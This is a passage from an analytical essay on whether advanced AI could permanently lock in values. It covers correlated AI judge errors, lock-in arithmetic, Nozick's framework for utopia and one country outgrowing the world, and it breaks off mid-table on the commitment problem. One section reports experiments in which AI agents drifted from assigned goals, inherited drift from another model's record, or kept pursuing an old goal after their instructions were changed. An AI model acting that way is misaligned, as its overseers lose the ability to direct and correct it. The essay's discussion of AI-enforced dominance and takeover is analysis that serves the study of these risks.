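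Today's AI models share many of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges and found 51 items, about 5 per cent of the total, on which all nine were wrong. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one. If *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, *N* judges are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here *ρ* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. At that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for AI agents that vote on an answer.

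Voting can even lower accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting didn't always select it. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

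These studies measured wrong answers, and a change of values might behave differently. Finnveden and colleagues recommend using votes among copies only to correct drift that is effectively random. For high-stakes decisions, they also suggest giving each copy the evidence in a different order and having copies that know less about the case check those that know more. Changing the order would reveal a judgement that depended on it, but not an argument that misled every copy regardless of order.

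### Which causes of change AI would remove

MacAskill argues that values could become permanent despite history's turbulence, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still comes to rest. The comparison is only as good as the reasons for thinking that the causes of change will stop. AI would remove some of these causes directly, and others only if one power already dominated the world.

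Death is the easiest source of change to remove, since software doesn't age. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. It is uncertain how much difference removing death would make. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, in which ending ageing would have kept the average dictator in power for only four more years. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), points out that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely and still change their values. Immortality alone isn't enough for lock-in, but Finnveden and colleagues rely more on alignment and constant checking.

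AI would have its most distinctive effect on rebellion. Unlike human soldiers and officials, aligned AI forces would never stage a coup or refuse an order, and they could also put down a revolt by everyone else. MacAskill thinks a future dictator might not need to watch the population, because most of it could be artificial beings designed to approve of the regime.

Foreign pressure can also bring change. War ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853, and then rearmed. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, considers competition between societies the cause of change that technology is least likely to remove. He explains in *Weak point in “most important century”*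 that societies of digital people could still attack one another. Competition might end if one power took a decisive lead, if the great powers divided up space and kept to their agreement, or if settlements in space proved much easier to defend than to attack.

Diversity might disappear even if competition continued. Karnofsky describes a future in which the hardest-working and most aggressive beings crowd out the rest, until most of the galaxy's inhabitants do little except strive for resources. Nobody would have chosen or enforced these values. He contrasts this with lock-in by governments and with a third possibility, "true dynamism", which might survive only if people deliberately protected it. He is far from confident in this reasoning.

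New technology has also changed values. Farming brought people into larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. AI would at first make such upheavals more frequent. They would end at technological maturity, when people or machines have invented every major technology. Finnveden and colleagues expect these upheavals to stop mattering sooner under a dominant power, which could adopt any useful invention before a weaker group could exploit it.

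A reader replying to MacAskill's summary on the forum LessWrong, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, objects that redesigned minds would speed up change, like a faster kind of evolution, and that those who fixed their values would lose to those who could still adapt. This is a good objection in a world of rivals, but it has much less force under a singleton, which has no rival to lose to.

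### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime doesn't need all these protections at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to stay in power for ten years. It uses those years to secure its power for the next twenty, and those twenty to secure it for the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period, and halves that risk in each later one. The chance that it never loses power is

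0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81.

Almost all the danger comes early, so a government that survives the first few periods is nearly safe for good. If the risk instead stayed at 10 per cent in every period, the government would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, about a 1 in 38,000 chance of surviving a hundred, and no chance of lasting for ever.

A government has a chance of lasting forever only if its risk of falling in each period shrinks fast enough. If the risk started at 10 per cent and then dropped to a half, a third, a quarter of that and so on, the government would certainly fall eventually, though it might take an extremely long time. Lengthening the periods also helps a government last. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent per period but the periods lasted 10, 20, 40 years and so on, the government would have about a 17 per cent chance of lasting more than a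 million years.

Past states did not follow this pattern. Marten Scheffer and colleagues, in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose for about its first 200 years and then levelled off. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the sample covered 324 states over five millennia. Some lasted for thousands of years, but a constant risk ends every state eventually. MacAskill's calculation therefore depends on AI giving rulers a way to keep reducing the risk, which they have never had. An undiscovered flaw in every copy of the AI could keep the risk from falling below a certain level. That might make little practical difference, since a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century would still leave a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a million years.

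The same arithmetic applies to open societies. Karnofsky notes that a society opposed to lock-in has endless opportunities to change its mind, and a few years under a government in favour of lock-in might be enough to bring it about. If the chance of this were 0.1 per cent each year, the cumulative chance would reach 63 per cent within a thousand years. A society that wanted to stay open indefinitely would also have to reduce its annual risk quickly, which means making some of its own institutions very stable.

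### Whether an AI's values would drift

Error correction can't stop an AI from changing as it learns, even though it can keep a stored file intact. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an AI's values may be spread through its habits of thought, as a person's seem to be, rather than held in a separate part that engineers could seal off. Values also depend on concepts, which can stop fitting the world. Suppose the constitution requires one vote for each person, and a citizen then makes a thousand digital copies of himself. The reloaded AGI has to learn what a copy is before it can rule on the case, and its ruling may depend on how someone explains copying to it.

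It would be hard to say whether that ruling applied the old value or replaced it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that evaluators have no agreed criterion for goal drift in today's AI agents, and that telling drift from acceptable adaptation remains an open problem. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats drift as distinct from a loss of accuracy, so an agent could keep doing its work well while its objective changed. It identifies compaction, in which an agent condenses its earlier record to save space, as one cause of drift.

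In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent can pass drift on to another. They told AI agents to maximise profit for a fictional hedge fund, while news and messages pushed them to cut emissions instead. The older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted from the goal, while the newer models held to it for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. But when the newer models had to continue from GPT-4o-mini's record, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the stock-trading experiments.

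In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, apparently guided by their own past behaviour. Stronger models have since replaced all the models tested, and a simulated hedge fund is very different from a world government. The results support going back to a clean original, since drift spread through the record, although a judge would still need to read some of a case's history to decide it.

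An institution that feared drift enough could refuse to consider troubling arguments. Finnveden and colleagues say that it could halt its own philosophical progress and, with enough power, everyone else's. This would make lock-in much easier, but every polity would lose its freedom to revise its values. They think this probably wouldn't happen, because if the AI systems in charge were truly stable, everyone else's opinions wouldn't threaten them.

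They also allow that all institutions that reflect seriously might end up with similar values, perhaps because there are moral truths to find. In that case, only institutions that refused to reflect could keep a wide variety of values.

### Whether a dominant power could stay united

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that lock-in is impossible because neither minds nor polities can ever be fully unified. Acting on a value changes the world so that the value no longer fits it. The essay's example is American liberty, which may have been a clear idea in the 18th century but has become ambiguous through its own success. Large powers also need armies, intelligence agencies and industries, each with its own interests. An outside enemy makes these factions cooperate, but a singleton has none, so the essay predicts that they would turn on one another.

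The essay also cites mathematical results, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that limit what a formal system can prove about itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years trying to design an AI that could provably keep its values as it improved itself, and did not succeed. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a ruler could do without proof if the risk of failure was low enough, and testing might show that it was.

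The argument from factions is harder to dismiss, because Finnveden and colleagues also expect conflict if each part of an institution interprets its values separately. They suggest a central interpreter to settle disputes. Palladium argues that the centre will either lose touch with the factions or absorb so much of their conflict that it becomes incoherent. But its examples come from human institutions, whose members have ambitions of their own. The two sides disagree about whether AI systems with a common goal would develop rival ambitions, and nobody has run anything like the institutions they describe.

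Hanson used to think that a world government probably wouldn't last long, but in *Beware Competent World Govt* he worries that a competent one could. His example is futarchy, a system in which people choose goals and use betting markets to select the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy with the goals of preserving itself and pleasing its residents might suppress every rival while humanity dwindled comfortably towards extinction. AI could make a world government similarly competent without futarchy.

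Small polities shouldn't count on the collapse of a dominant power to free them. Palladium predicts wars between the fragments of such a power, and war destroys values that don't help to win it.

### Locking in a rule that protects diversity

MacAskill opposes locking in today's best guesses. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of their February 2026 interview, MacAskill thinks this could permanently entrench errors that nobody can yet see. In a passage from his book *What We Owe the Future*, quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he prefers open-minded values if lock-in is bound to happen, and no lock-in at all if people can avoid it. But the book also describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in much more.

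Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest an institution that resists all changes except those made through a few processes it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. Under such a rule, polities might be barred from conquering one another and anyone might be free to leave. A mistake in this rule would usually do less damage than a mistake in a complete moral code, because polities could still correct their views on everything the rule didn't cover.

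Even a narrow rule contains moral judgements, though. The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and it barred amendments to that clause until the same year. The clause protected diversity in one sense, since it let each state decide for itself, but the people it harmed had no vote. If the drafters had set no end date and had an AGI to enforce the clause, it might still apply today.

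Letting people amend the rule would help with such mistakes, but a majority could then vote to abolish the protection. A compromise might allow only amendments that extend the protection. Somebody would still have to decide which amendments qualify, and some would be hard to classify. For example, a ban on slavery gives individuals more freedom but reduces the freedom of polities.

Hanson objects that an authority strong enough to limit competition between nations, or to guarantee centuries of calm reflection, could also impose its own values, a danger he thinks MacAskill overlooks. It would use largely the same tools for either purpose, namely loyal AI forces, surveillance and checks on successors. MacAskill now accepts part of this objection, writing that the world might at first commit only to some minimal moral norms, which could then lead inexorably to a much more thorough lock-in.

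## A system that enforces only a few rules and leaves the rest to each polity

A dominant AI system could keep the peace between polities, guarantee that people may leave them, forbid a few acts everywhere and let each polity decide the rest. It would not have to choose a way of life for anyone. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton of this kind acting as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions". Philosophers have debated such arrangements for fifty years, mostly without AI in mind.

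### Nozick's framework for utopia

The best-known version of this idea comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Most of the book defends a minimal state, which protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else. The last part tries to show that such a state could also be inspiring. Nozick argues that utopia must be a "framework for utopias", in which people who share an idea of the good life can live by it together but may not impose it on others. John Danaher notes on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) that this argument is independent of the rest of the book, so a reader can accept it while rejecting Nozick's views on tax and property.

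Nozick gives three arguments for the framework. The first is that people differ so much that no single community would suit them all. The second is that good things conflict, and people who agree on what is good may still weigh it differently. The third is that even if one kind of society were best for everyone, which he thinks is false, somebody would still have to discover it. Nozick doubts that anyone could do this by design, and asks readers to picture cavemen sitting together to work out the best possible society for all time. He prefers a filter, which starts with many candidates and discards the failures. People try different communities, and leave or change the ones they dislike. Some communities die out, others split or are imitated, and people can revive an abandoned idea when circumstances change.

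He adds that people must actually try these ideas, not just simulate them on a computer. Like the instrumental case for diversity, this third argument would weaken if a superintelligence could predict the results. The first two would still hold, because even with good predictions, people would differ and would have to decide how to weigh one good against another.

Communities within the framework can be much stricter than the framework itself. They may ban books, restrict sexual conduct or share all income. A kibbutz may forbid members to keep their own wages, because allowing this would make it a different sort of place. Nozick does not give nations the same freedom, because their citizens mostly never meet and don't own the land together, whereas members of a small community can't avoid one another and may own their land jointly. Most of today's states are nations in this sense, so Nozick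 would let them impose far less on their citizens than a kibbutz may impose on its members.

The framework needs a central authority to stop communities from invading one another, settle their disputes and enforce each person's right to leave. Nozick writes that he has nothing special to say about how to control that authority beyond the existing literature on federations and the separation of powers.

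### The archipelago proposals

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2003), in *The liberal archipelago*, bases a free society on freedom of association. Groups may live as they please, even if they reject freedom and tolerance, as long as their members are free to leave. The Mises Institute's *The Inviolable Conscience* illustrates his view with religious groups that keep women at home. In his view, if the state ended the practice, it would violate the consciences of everyone who wanted to continue it, and a woman who objects has not lost her liberty as long as she may freely leave.

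The blogger Scott Alexander tells a similar story as a fable in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals an unknown chain of islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservative Christians found one colony, social justice activists found another, and dieters found a third where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the staff room. A united government, UniGov, keeps the colonies from fighting and gives anyone who asks a free ticket out.

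In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Max Ramsahoye (2026) applies the idea to a world with AGI. He rates a world by how well its cultures reproduce themselves and how easily people and ideas move between them, and he wants both to be high. Weak cultures with open borders might all give way to a single aggressive one, while strong cultures with closed borders might trap their members. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote the article's passage on this dilemma, calls it the symmetry problem because barriers that keep a conquering culture out also keep dissatisfied members in. He writes that it is an open empirical question whether a community could keep out such a culture and still let its own members leave.

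These proposals differ in detail, but they need the same four premises:

1. A system can protect peace and exit with only a few rules.
2. People can really leave a polity they reject.
3. The rules are neutral between ways of life.
4. The enforcer does what the rules require and nothing more.

If all four are true, polities with opposed values can live side by side under a power that none of them could resist.

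### Whether the rules can stay few

Alexander tells his fable to support the proposal, but it is also good evidence against the first premise. UniGov begins by banning war, then acts against colonies whose carbon emissions harm the others, and next stops colonies from broadcasting films and ideas to neighbours who don't want them. It goes on to pass strict laws on raising children and send a teacher to every colony. Finally, it taxes people who grow up or raise children at a high-tax colony's expense and then move away to avoid paying their share. Alexander writes that UniGov "does very very little", but by this point it has an army, a climate policy, a school curriculum, a tax code and control over broadcasting.

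Each addition answers a real threat to peace, exit or a colony's independence, so it is hard to say where the list should have stopped. Alexander himself warns that a strict principle of harm, which lets a government act only against violence and theft, can loosen to cover indirect harms such as tobacco advertising. People then fight over whose way of life does indirect harm. Polities could have the same fights, for example over low taxes that draw away another polity's employers or relaxed drug laws that supply its smugglers.

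*Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, by Natural Rights Libertarian, recounts a related objection to Nozick from Kukathas's *E pluribus plurum*. Kukathas argues that a state that guards the right to leave must collect taxes, which could ruin communities that produce little surplus, and must also decide how leaving works. He concludes that anarchy would protect Nozick's framework better. The point about taxes may not apply to a dominant AI system, which could fund itself by running its own industry, but anarchy is no longer an option once such a system exists.

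Even the single rule "anyone may leave" requires a body of case law. Nozick asks whether a woman may leave a village that paid for her education in return for her promise to use her skills there. He also asks what people may take with them, and whether they may leave to escape punishment. Some designers of online communities have hoped to remove the need for moderators' discretion by writing fixed rules into software. Benjamin Sobel and James Grimmelmann, in *No Mods, No Masters*, call that hope a mirage. An AI judge might decide cases like Nozick's quickly and cheaply, but it would still be using judgement.

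Defenders can reply that whether a system's remit is narrow depends more on what it rules about than on how many rulings it makes. A court that decides a million cases about exit and none about marriage has left marriage alone. This reply supports a weaker premise, that the system has few purposes rather than few rules. Its charter might limit it to protecting peace and exit, and require it to choose the measure that interfered least with the polities, but the system would then have to judge how much each measure interfered.

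### Whether people can really leave

Nozick's framework started as a thought experiment in which people create worlds by imagining them and move freely between them. If nobody wants to leave a world, it must be the best one for everybody in it. Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, explains why this doesn't carry over directly to real communities. A person may stay because moving is too expensive or because someone would stop her. A stable community is therefore the one its members like best only if moving costs nothing and nobody coerces them.

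Nozick writes that "If you don't like it here, don't join" is a stronger answer than "If you don't like it here, leave", because people put down roots. He suggests that members could sign a contract entitling them to compensation if the community changes, and use the money to move. That helps people who join as adults, but those born in the community never had a chance to negotiate one.

A Hutterite colony in Manitoba expelled lifelong members for joining another church, and they asked for a share of the colony's property. Canada's Supreme Court refused in 1970 because Hutterites own everything in common. A dominant AI system could easily pay such people enough to start again, but it could not restore their parents' company or, in their old neighbours' eyes, their hope of heaven.

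The freedom to leave would protect people even less if a polity could remove their wish to leave. Ramsahoye warns that states with advanced AI might manufacture members who shared the state's values from the start. Nobody would then leave, even if the border were open. To prevent this, the system would need a rule about how polities may form minds, which would extend its reach to how children are raised.

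### Children who have never heard of anywhere else

Even an ordinary upbringing can keep children from learning that they could live elsewhere. Nozick accepts that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, but notes that their community may think it important that they never hear of a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. Alexander would require every child to attend a class where a UniGov representative describes the other colonies and explains how to leave.

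Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* opposes compulsory schooling. It argues that a community has to trade for medicine and much else, so it must already teach its children some marketable skill, and that traders bring news from outside. Officials could also use compulsory lessons to teach approved opinions on disputed questions. The essay proposes instead that adults who received a very poor education as children be able to sue their parents or community leaders.

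The lawsuit is a weak remedy, because someone raised in ignorance of the outside world probably doesn't know it has courts. The argument from trade is better, but AI could undermine it. A community whose own machines grew its food and treated its sick would have little reason to deal with strangers. A short class therefore seems close to the least that would give these children a real choice. Its supporters should admit, though, that it would prevent a community whose whole purpose was to raise children in one faith, undisturbed by others, from existing in the form it wanted.

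### A polity whose people nobody will admit, and one that everybody leaves

A right to leave is useless unless another polity will admit the people leaving. In July 1938 delegates from 32 countries met at Évian, in France, to discuss refugees from Nazi Germany, and almost all the countries declined to admit many more. Under a minimal enforcer, polities might likewise refuse everyone from a place they feared or despised. The enforcer could order them to take a quota, but control over membership is a large part of self-government. If a polity of 2,000 people had to admit 3,000 voters, the newcomers could outvote the existing members and take control of its government.

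Alexander gives UniGov a capital that accepts anyone, so people can always leave their colony without another colony being forced to take them. But the dominant system would rule the capital directly, and the capital would grow whenever other places refused migrants. If enough of them did, leaving home would usually mean moving to the one place that didn't govern itself. Alexander also offers a ship to any group that wants to start a new colony. On Earth, existing states own nearly all the land, so one of them would have to give some up.

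Nozick has no objection to a community losing all its members. Each community must win people's "voluntary adherence", and he expects them to abandon some. But people who leave a community don't always prefer to live elsewhere. The last 36 people on the Scottish island of St Kilda left at their own request in 1930, after so many others had gone that the rest could hardly manage.

Suppose a village has 100 people. The first will leave whatever happens, the second will leave if one person has gone, the third if two have gone, and so on. The first departure triggers the second, the second triggers the third, and the departures continue until the village is empty. The filter has then removed a community that 99 of its 100 members preferred to anywhere else when everyone lived there.

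On Bader's reading, the framework values variety only because people want different things, and if everyone wanted the same thing, a single community would be right. Someone who wants cultures to survive for their own sake would have to add subsidies or make movement harder. *governance ideology*, by the blogger alicemaz, discusses an example of restricted movement from the web novel *To the Stars*. In the novel, an AI-run government guarantees a right to leave its space colonies but restricts travel and communication between them because Earth has already become a monoculture. These restrictions make it harder for colonists who want to leave to learn about their destination and to reach it.

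### Practices that outsiders call cruel

A polity might require every 13-year-old to endure a week of severe pain to become a full member. The adults say the ritual made them who they are, while their neighbours call it the torture of children. A 13-year-old can hardly use a right to leave, so the enforcer must either permit the ritual or forbid it, and it takes a side either way.

Kukathas quotes critics who say that his archipelago could become a "mosaic of tyrannies". He replies that states have a long record of disastrous interventions. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, thinks this record is a reason to intervene cautiously, not to rule out intervention, and would let the state remove a child whose parents fall below a minimum standard of care. That seems right for an ordinary state, whose mistakes stop at its borders. A dominant system might make fewer mistakes,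 but it could make the same mistake in every polity at once.

Nozick defends the neutrality of such rules by arguing that a rule is not biased merely because it affects some people more than others, as a law against theft affects thieves. He thinks it would be biased only if it had no independent justification. This is a fair point, but the dispute then becomes about what justifies the rule, and the polity with the ritual rejects the justification.

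Bader defends a more careful kind of neutrality, in which the framework can in principle satisfy everyone's preferences about the community they live in. Even people who want to convert the world by force can have a community run on their own principles, as long as they don't impose it on anyone else. Bader concedes that any overall arrangement imposes its ideals on people who would prefer a different one. But no arrangement could satisfy everyone's preferences about how other people live, because those preferences contradict one another. This defence has a gap in the case of the painful ritual, where it is unclear whether a parent's wishes for a child concern the parent's own life or someone else's.

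### Sen's paradox with two polities

Ignoring what polities want for one another has a drawback even when no children are involved. The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that no method of ranking social outcomes can meet three modest conditions together: it must work whatever people's preferences are, give each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes, and respect the Pareto principle, which holds that society should rank one outcome above another if everyone prefers it.

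Suppose two polities, Northmark and Southmere, each decide whether to allow a casino. Northmark thinks gambling corrupts people, but would rather run a casino itself, under strict supervision, than have Southmere run one carelessly. Southmere likes gambling and thinks Northmark's people need it even more than its own do. They rank the four possible outcomes as follows.

| Rank | Northmark | Southmere |
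|---|---|---|
| 1 | No casino | A casino in each |
| 2 | Only in Northmark | Only in Northmark |
| 3 | Only in Southmere | Only in Southmere |
| 4 | A casino in each | No casino |

If Southmere has no casino, it is Northmark's business whether Northmark has one, and Northmark prefers not to. "No casino" must therefore rank above "only in Northmark". If Northmark has no casino, it is Southmere's business whether Southmere has one, and Southmere wants one. "Only in Southmere" must therefore rank above "no casino". Both polities prefer "only in Northmark" to "only in Southmere", so by the Pareto principle it must rank higher. Together these give

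no casino > only in Northmark > only in Southmere > no casino,

which goes round in a circle, so there is no best outcome.

In practice, each polity would decide for itself. Whatever the other does, Northmark is better off without a casino and Southmere is better off with one. Southmere therefore has the only casino. Both polities rank this outcome third, and both would prefer the only casino to be in Northmark.

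Nozick thinks Sen has misunderstood rights. If a man has the right to choose between New York and Massachusetts and picks Massachusetts, society should not rank outcomes in which he lives in New York. People exercise their rights first, which removes some options, and society chooses among the rest. Under this rule Northmark and Southmere know who decides what, and the circle disappears. But both still prefer another outcome to the one they get, so Nozick has abandoned the Pareto principle rather than reconciled it with rights.

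A trade looks like a better solution, but it would need an enforcer. Northmark could promise to open a casino if Southmere promised to ban them, and both would get their second choice. But each would then gain by cheating, Northmark by closing its casino and Southmere by opening one. To enforce the deal, the system would have to raid card games in Southmere and keep a casino open in Northmark against the wishes of the people who live there. If it declined because this was outside its remit, the deal would probably fail.

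In Sen's original example, a prude and a libertine care about which of them reads a racy novel. They agree that the prude alone will read it, and Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a passage reporting Sen's view that this is an illiberal result. The reply that a bargain both of them wanted is not illiberal is convincing for two adults but less so for two polities, because a government signs the treaty and its citizens have to live with it, including those who opposed it and those born later. A treaty that either side could leave at a year's notice would protect those citizens better, but it would also be easier to abandon. The polities might also prefer a general rule against bargaining over each other's customs to a world in which every custom was open to negotiation. Trade can recover some of what both sides lose under protected spheres, but it makes those spheres smaller.

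The "republican" view of freedom requires more than freedom to choose. It also requires that nobody have the power to interfere with people arbitrarily, even if that power goes unused. Polities under a dominant system might well want this freedom. Christian List's *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (2004) shows that it leads to a version of the same paradox, and that ruling out the preferences that cause the paradox is not an easy way to avoid it.

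### Liberals of toleration and liberals of autonomy

Liberals disagree about what a minimal enforcer should protect. Kukathas and others who start from toleration want people with different convictions to live in peace, and they do not require a group to encourage its members to think for themselves. Those who start from autonomy want each person to be able to examine and change their way of life. The philosopher Will Kymlicka, a leading defender of this second view, would let a minority protect itself from the surrounding society but not restrict its own members' basic liberties.

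The US Supreme Court faced the issue in 1972, when it allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. A liberal who prioritizes toleration can welcome the decision because the Amish were harming nobody outside their community and their members could leave. A liberal who prioritizes autonomy may worry that a 14-year-old who stops studying has fewer lives to choose from. An enforcer built on toleration would provide little more than the means to leave, while one built on autonomy would also inspect schools and protect dissenters who stay, so that people could revise their inherited values as well as leave.

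Neither enforcer would be neutral. The autonomy version rejects communities that prize obedience. The toleration version gives parents and elders more power over the young, and even its basic rule rests on the premise that an individual may renounce a community. Religions that treat apostasy as a crime deny that premise. Some adults may also want to bind themselves permanently. Nozick believes that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, but an enforcer could not uphold such a contract and also guarantee that everyone may leave.

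Late in life, Nozick described ethics as having several layers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he thought a society should enforce only the "ethics of respect", a set of rights against interference. This layer reasonably describes what a minimal enforcer would impose, and it is plainly a moral view. A good reason to prefer it to a full moral code is that it leaves room for many more ways of life. Advocates make a stronger case when they admit who loses under it: people who believe they have a duty to convert others by force, communities that allow nobody to leave, and outsiders who must watch a practice they consider monstrous.

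### Keeping the enforcer within its remit

Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would try to extend its powers, since a machine might not share the tendency of large human bureaucracies to micromanage and expand. Even an AI with no ambition would face pressure to expand, because polities would keep asking it to stop a neighbour's cruelty or pollution, and any human directors it had might have ambitions of their own.

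Emergencies would add to the pressure. The government in *To the Stars* may suspend its citizens' core rights if an enemy invades Earth. Ramsahoye allows outsiders to use non-violent means to dismantle a regime that traps its people. He also holds that if cultures cannot defend themselves against expansionist ones, the system must exclude the expansionists, or possibly eliminate them. Somebody would have to decide which cultures count as expansionist. A missionary religion that won converts by honest argument might seem expansionist to the communities losing members to it.

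Alicemaz doubts that rules can bind a supreme ruler. If nobody can make the ruler obey the rules, the ruler can rewrite them, and if someone can, that person is the true ruler. But Alicemaz argues that nobody is really supreme in a complicated enough society, because many people and institutions will each act against someone who breaks the accepted rules. A judge, for example, can sentence a man to death but can't shoot him in the street. The plebeians of ancient Rome repeatedly won concessions from the ruling patricians by walking out of the city. They had this leverage because the patricians needed them as soldiers, but a dominant AI system might not need the people it governs.

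## Whether a dominant power can bind itself to treaties with weaker ones

Polities that could not resist a dominant power might still get it to promise to respect their borders and laws, or to share new technology with them. States usually keep such promises because, if they break them, other states may retaliate, stop trading or refuse the next agreement. A power with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore those consequences. Weaker polities would therefore have to make the promise binding while they still had some strength, which they might lose without being attacked.

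### How one country could outgrow the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the researcher Tom Davidson, asks whether the country that leads in AI could become dominant through economic growth alone. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and steady exponential growth of that kind leaves their relative sizes unchanged. AGI and capable robots might end that pattern, because a country could spend its output on making more workers. Those workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers, and each doubling would take less time than the last. (Most economists, Davidson acknowledges, don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.)

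A simple equation for such growth is dY/dt = Y², where *Y* is the size of the economy. The growth rate is then *Y* itself, so the larger economy always grows faster, even in percentage terms. An economy that starts at *Y₀* reaches

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − Y₀t).

If the leader starts at 1.0 and the follower at 0.9, their paths are as follows.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
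| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 | 12 |

A lead of 11 per cent has become a twelvefold one without theft, sabotage or war.

The formula gives infinite output at *t* = 1, so it can only describe growth before some physical limit stops it. That limit would help the follower, because it is on the same curve as the leader but 0.11 units of time behind. If the leader's growth began at 3 per cent a year, one unit of time would be about 33 years. If the leader then stopped growing at 100, the follower would catch up in less than four years.

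Davidson recognises this weakness and suggests that the leader could use its temporary advantage to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output might claim 90 per cent of the energy that doesn't, and would keep that share after other countries matched its technology.

One objection he considers is that countries trade, so a group of trading countries grows like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together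 already produce more than half.

A second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on firms in many countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. But the leader could withdraw from trade gradually, and if its economy doubled every year or even every week, it would soon recover.

Davidson finds a third objection more convincing. Followers can copy what the leader has to invent, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. A superintelligent American system might teach German workers to build better robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made the US richer.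 Davidson thinks it might do so as part of an alliance against authoritarian states, or after a coup by a small group that ran the economy through obedient AI.

Copying the leader's technology would protect followers only if they could do it fast enough. Engineers working at human speed might need a year to take apart an imported robot and learn to build one, and by then the leader's AI could have redesigned it several times. Followers would probably need advanced AI of their own, or reliable access to somebody else's.

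Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. Because this route is peaceful, a treaty against aggression would not prevent it, and weaker polities might have no obvious moment at which to resist.

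The dominant party might even be a company. Davidson imagines one with a monopoly on the most capable AI models that acquires $1 trillion worth of factories and robots. If these could double every month, the company would own $512 trillion worth after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. He thinks this is plausible but unlikely, partly because the company's government would have strong reasons to intervene.

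### The commitment problem

A country that sees a rival pulling ahead could try to negotiate an agreement early. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explains why such an agreement might fail even if both sides wanted it. War is destructive, so there is always some division of the disputed goods that both sides would prefer to fighting. But one side may later be able to gain by breaking the deal. This commitment problem can lead the other side to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

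Suppose two sides share benefits worth 1 each year, and whoever wins a war takes all the benefits from then on. The declining side has a chance *p* of winning now and *p′* of winning from next year. It values a benefit next year at *δ* times the same benefit today, and war costs it *c*. Fighting now is worth p/(1 − δ) − c to it. If it keeps the peace instead, it can receive at most 1 this year. Assume that from next year it gets a share equal to its new chance of winning, which is worth δp′/(1 − δ) today. It does better to fight now if

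p/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δp′/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

p − δp′ > (1 − δ)(1 + c).

(Fearon's own condition is slightly easier to meet, because in his model the stronger side later takes as much as it can without provoking a war.)

The table applies this to a tiny state and to a middle power, meaning a state with real economic or military weight that does not lead in frontier AI. In both cases *δ* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.1.

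| | Middle power | Tiny state |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning now, *p* | 0.4 | 0.05 |
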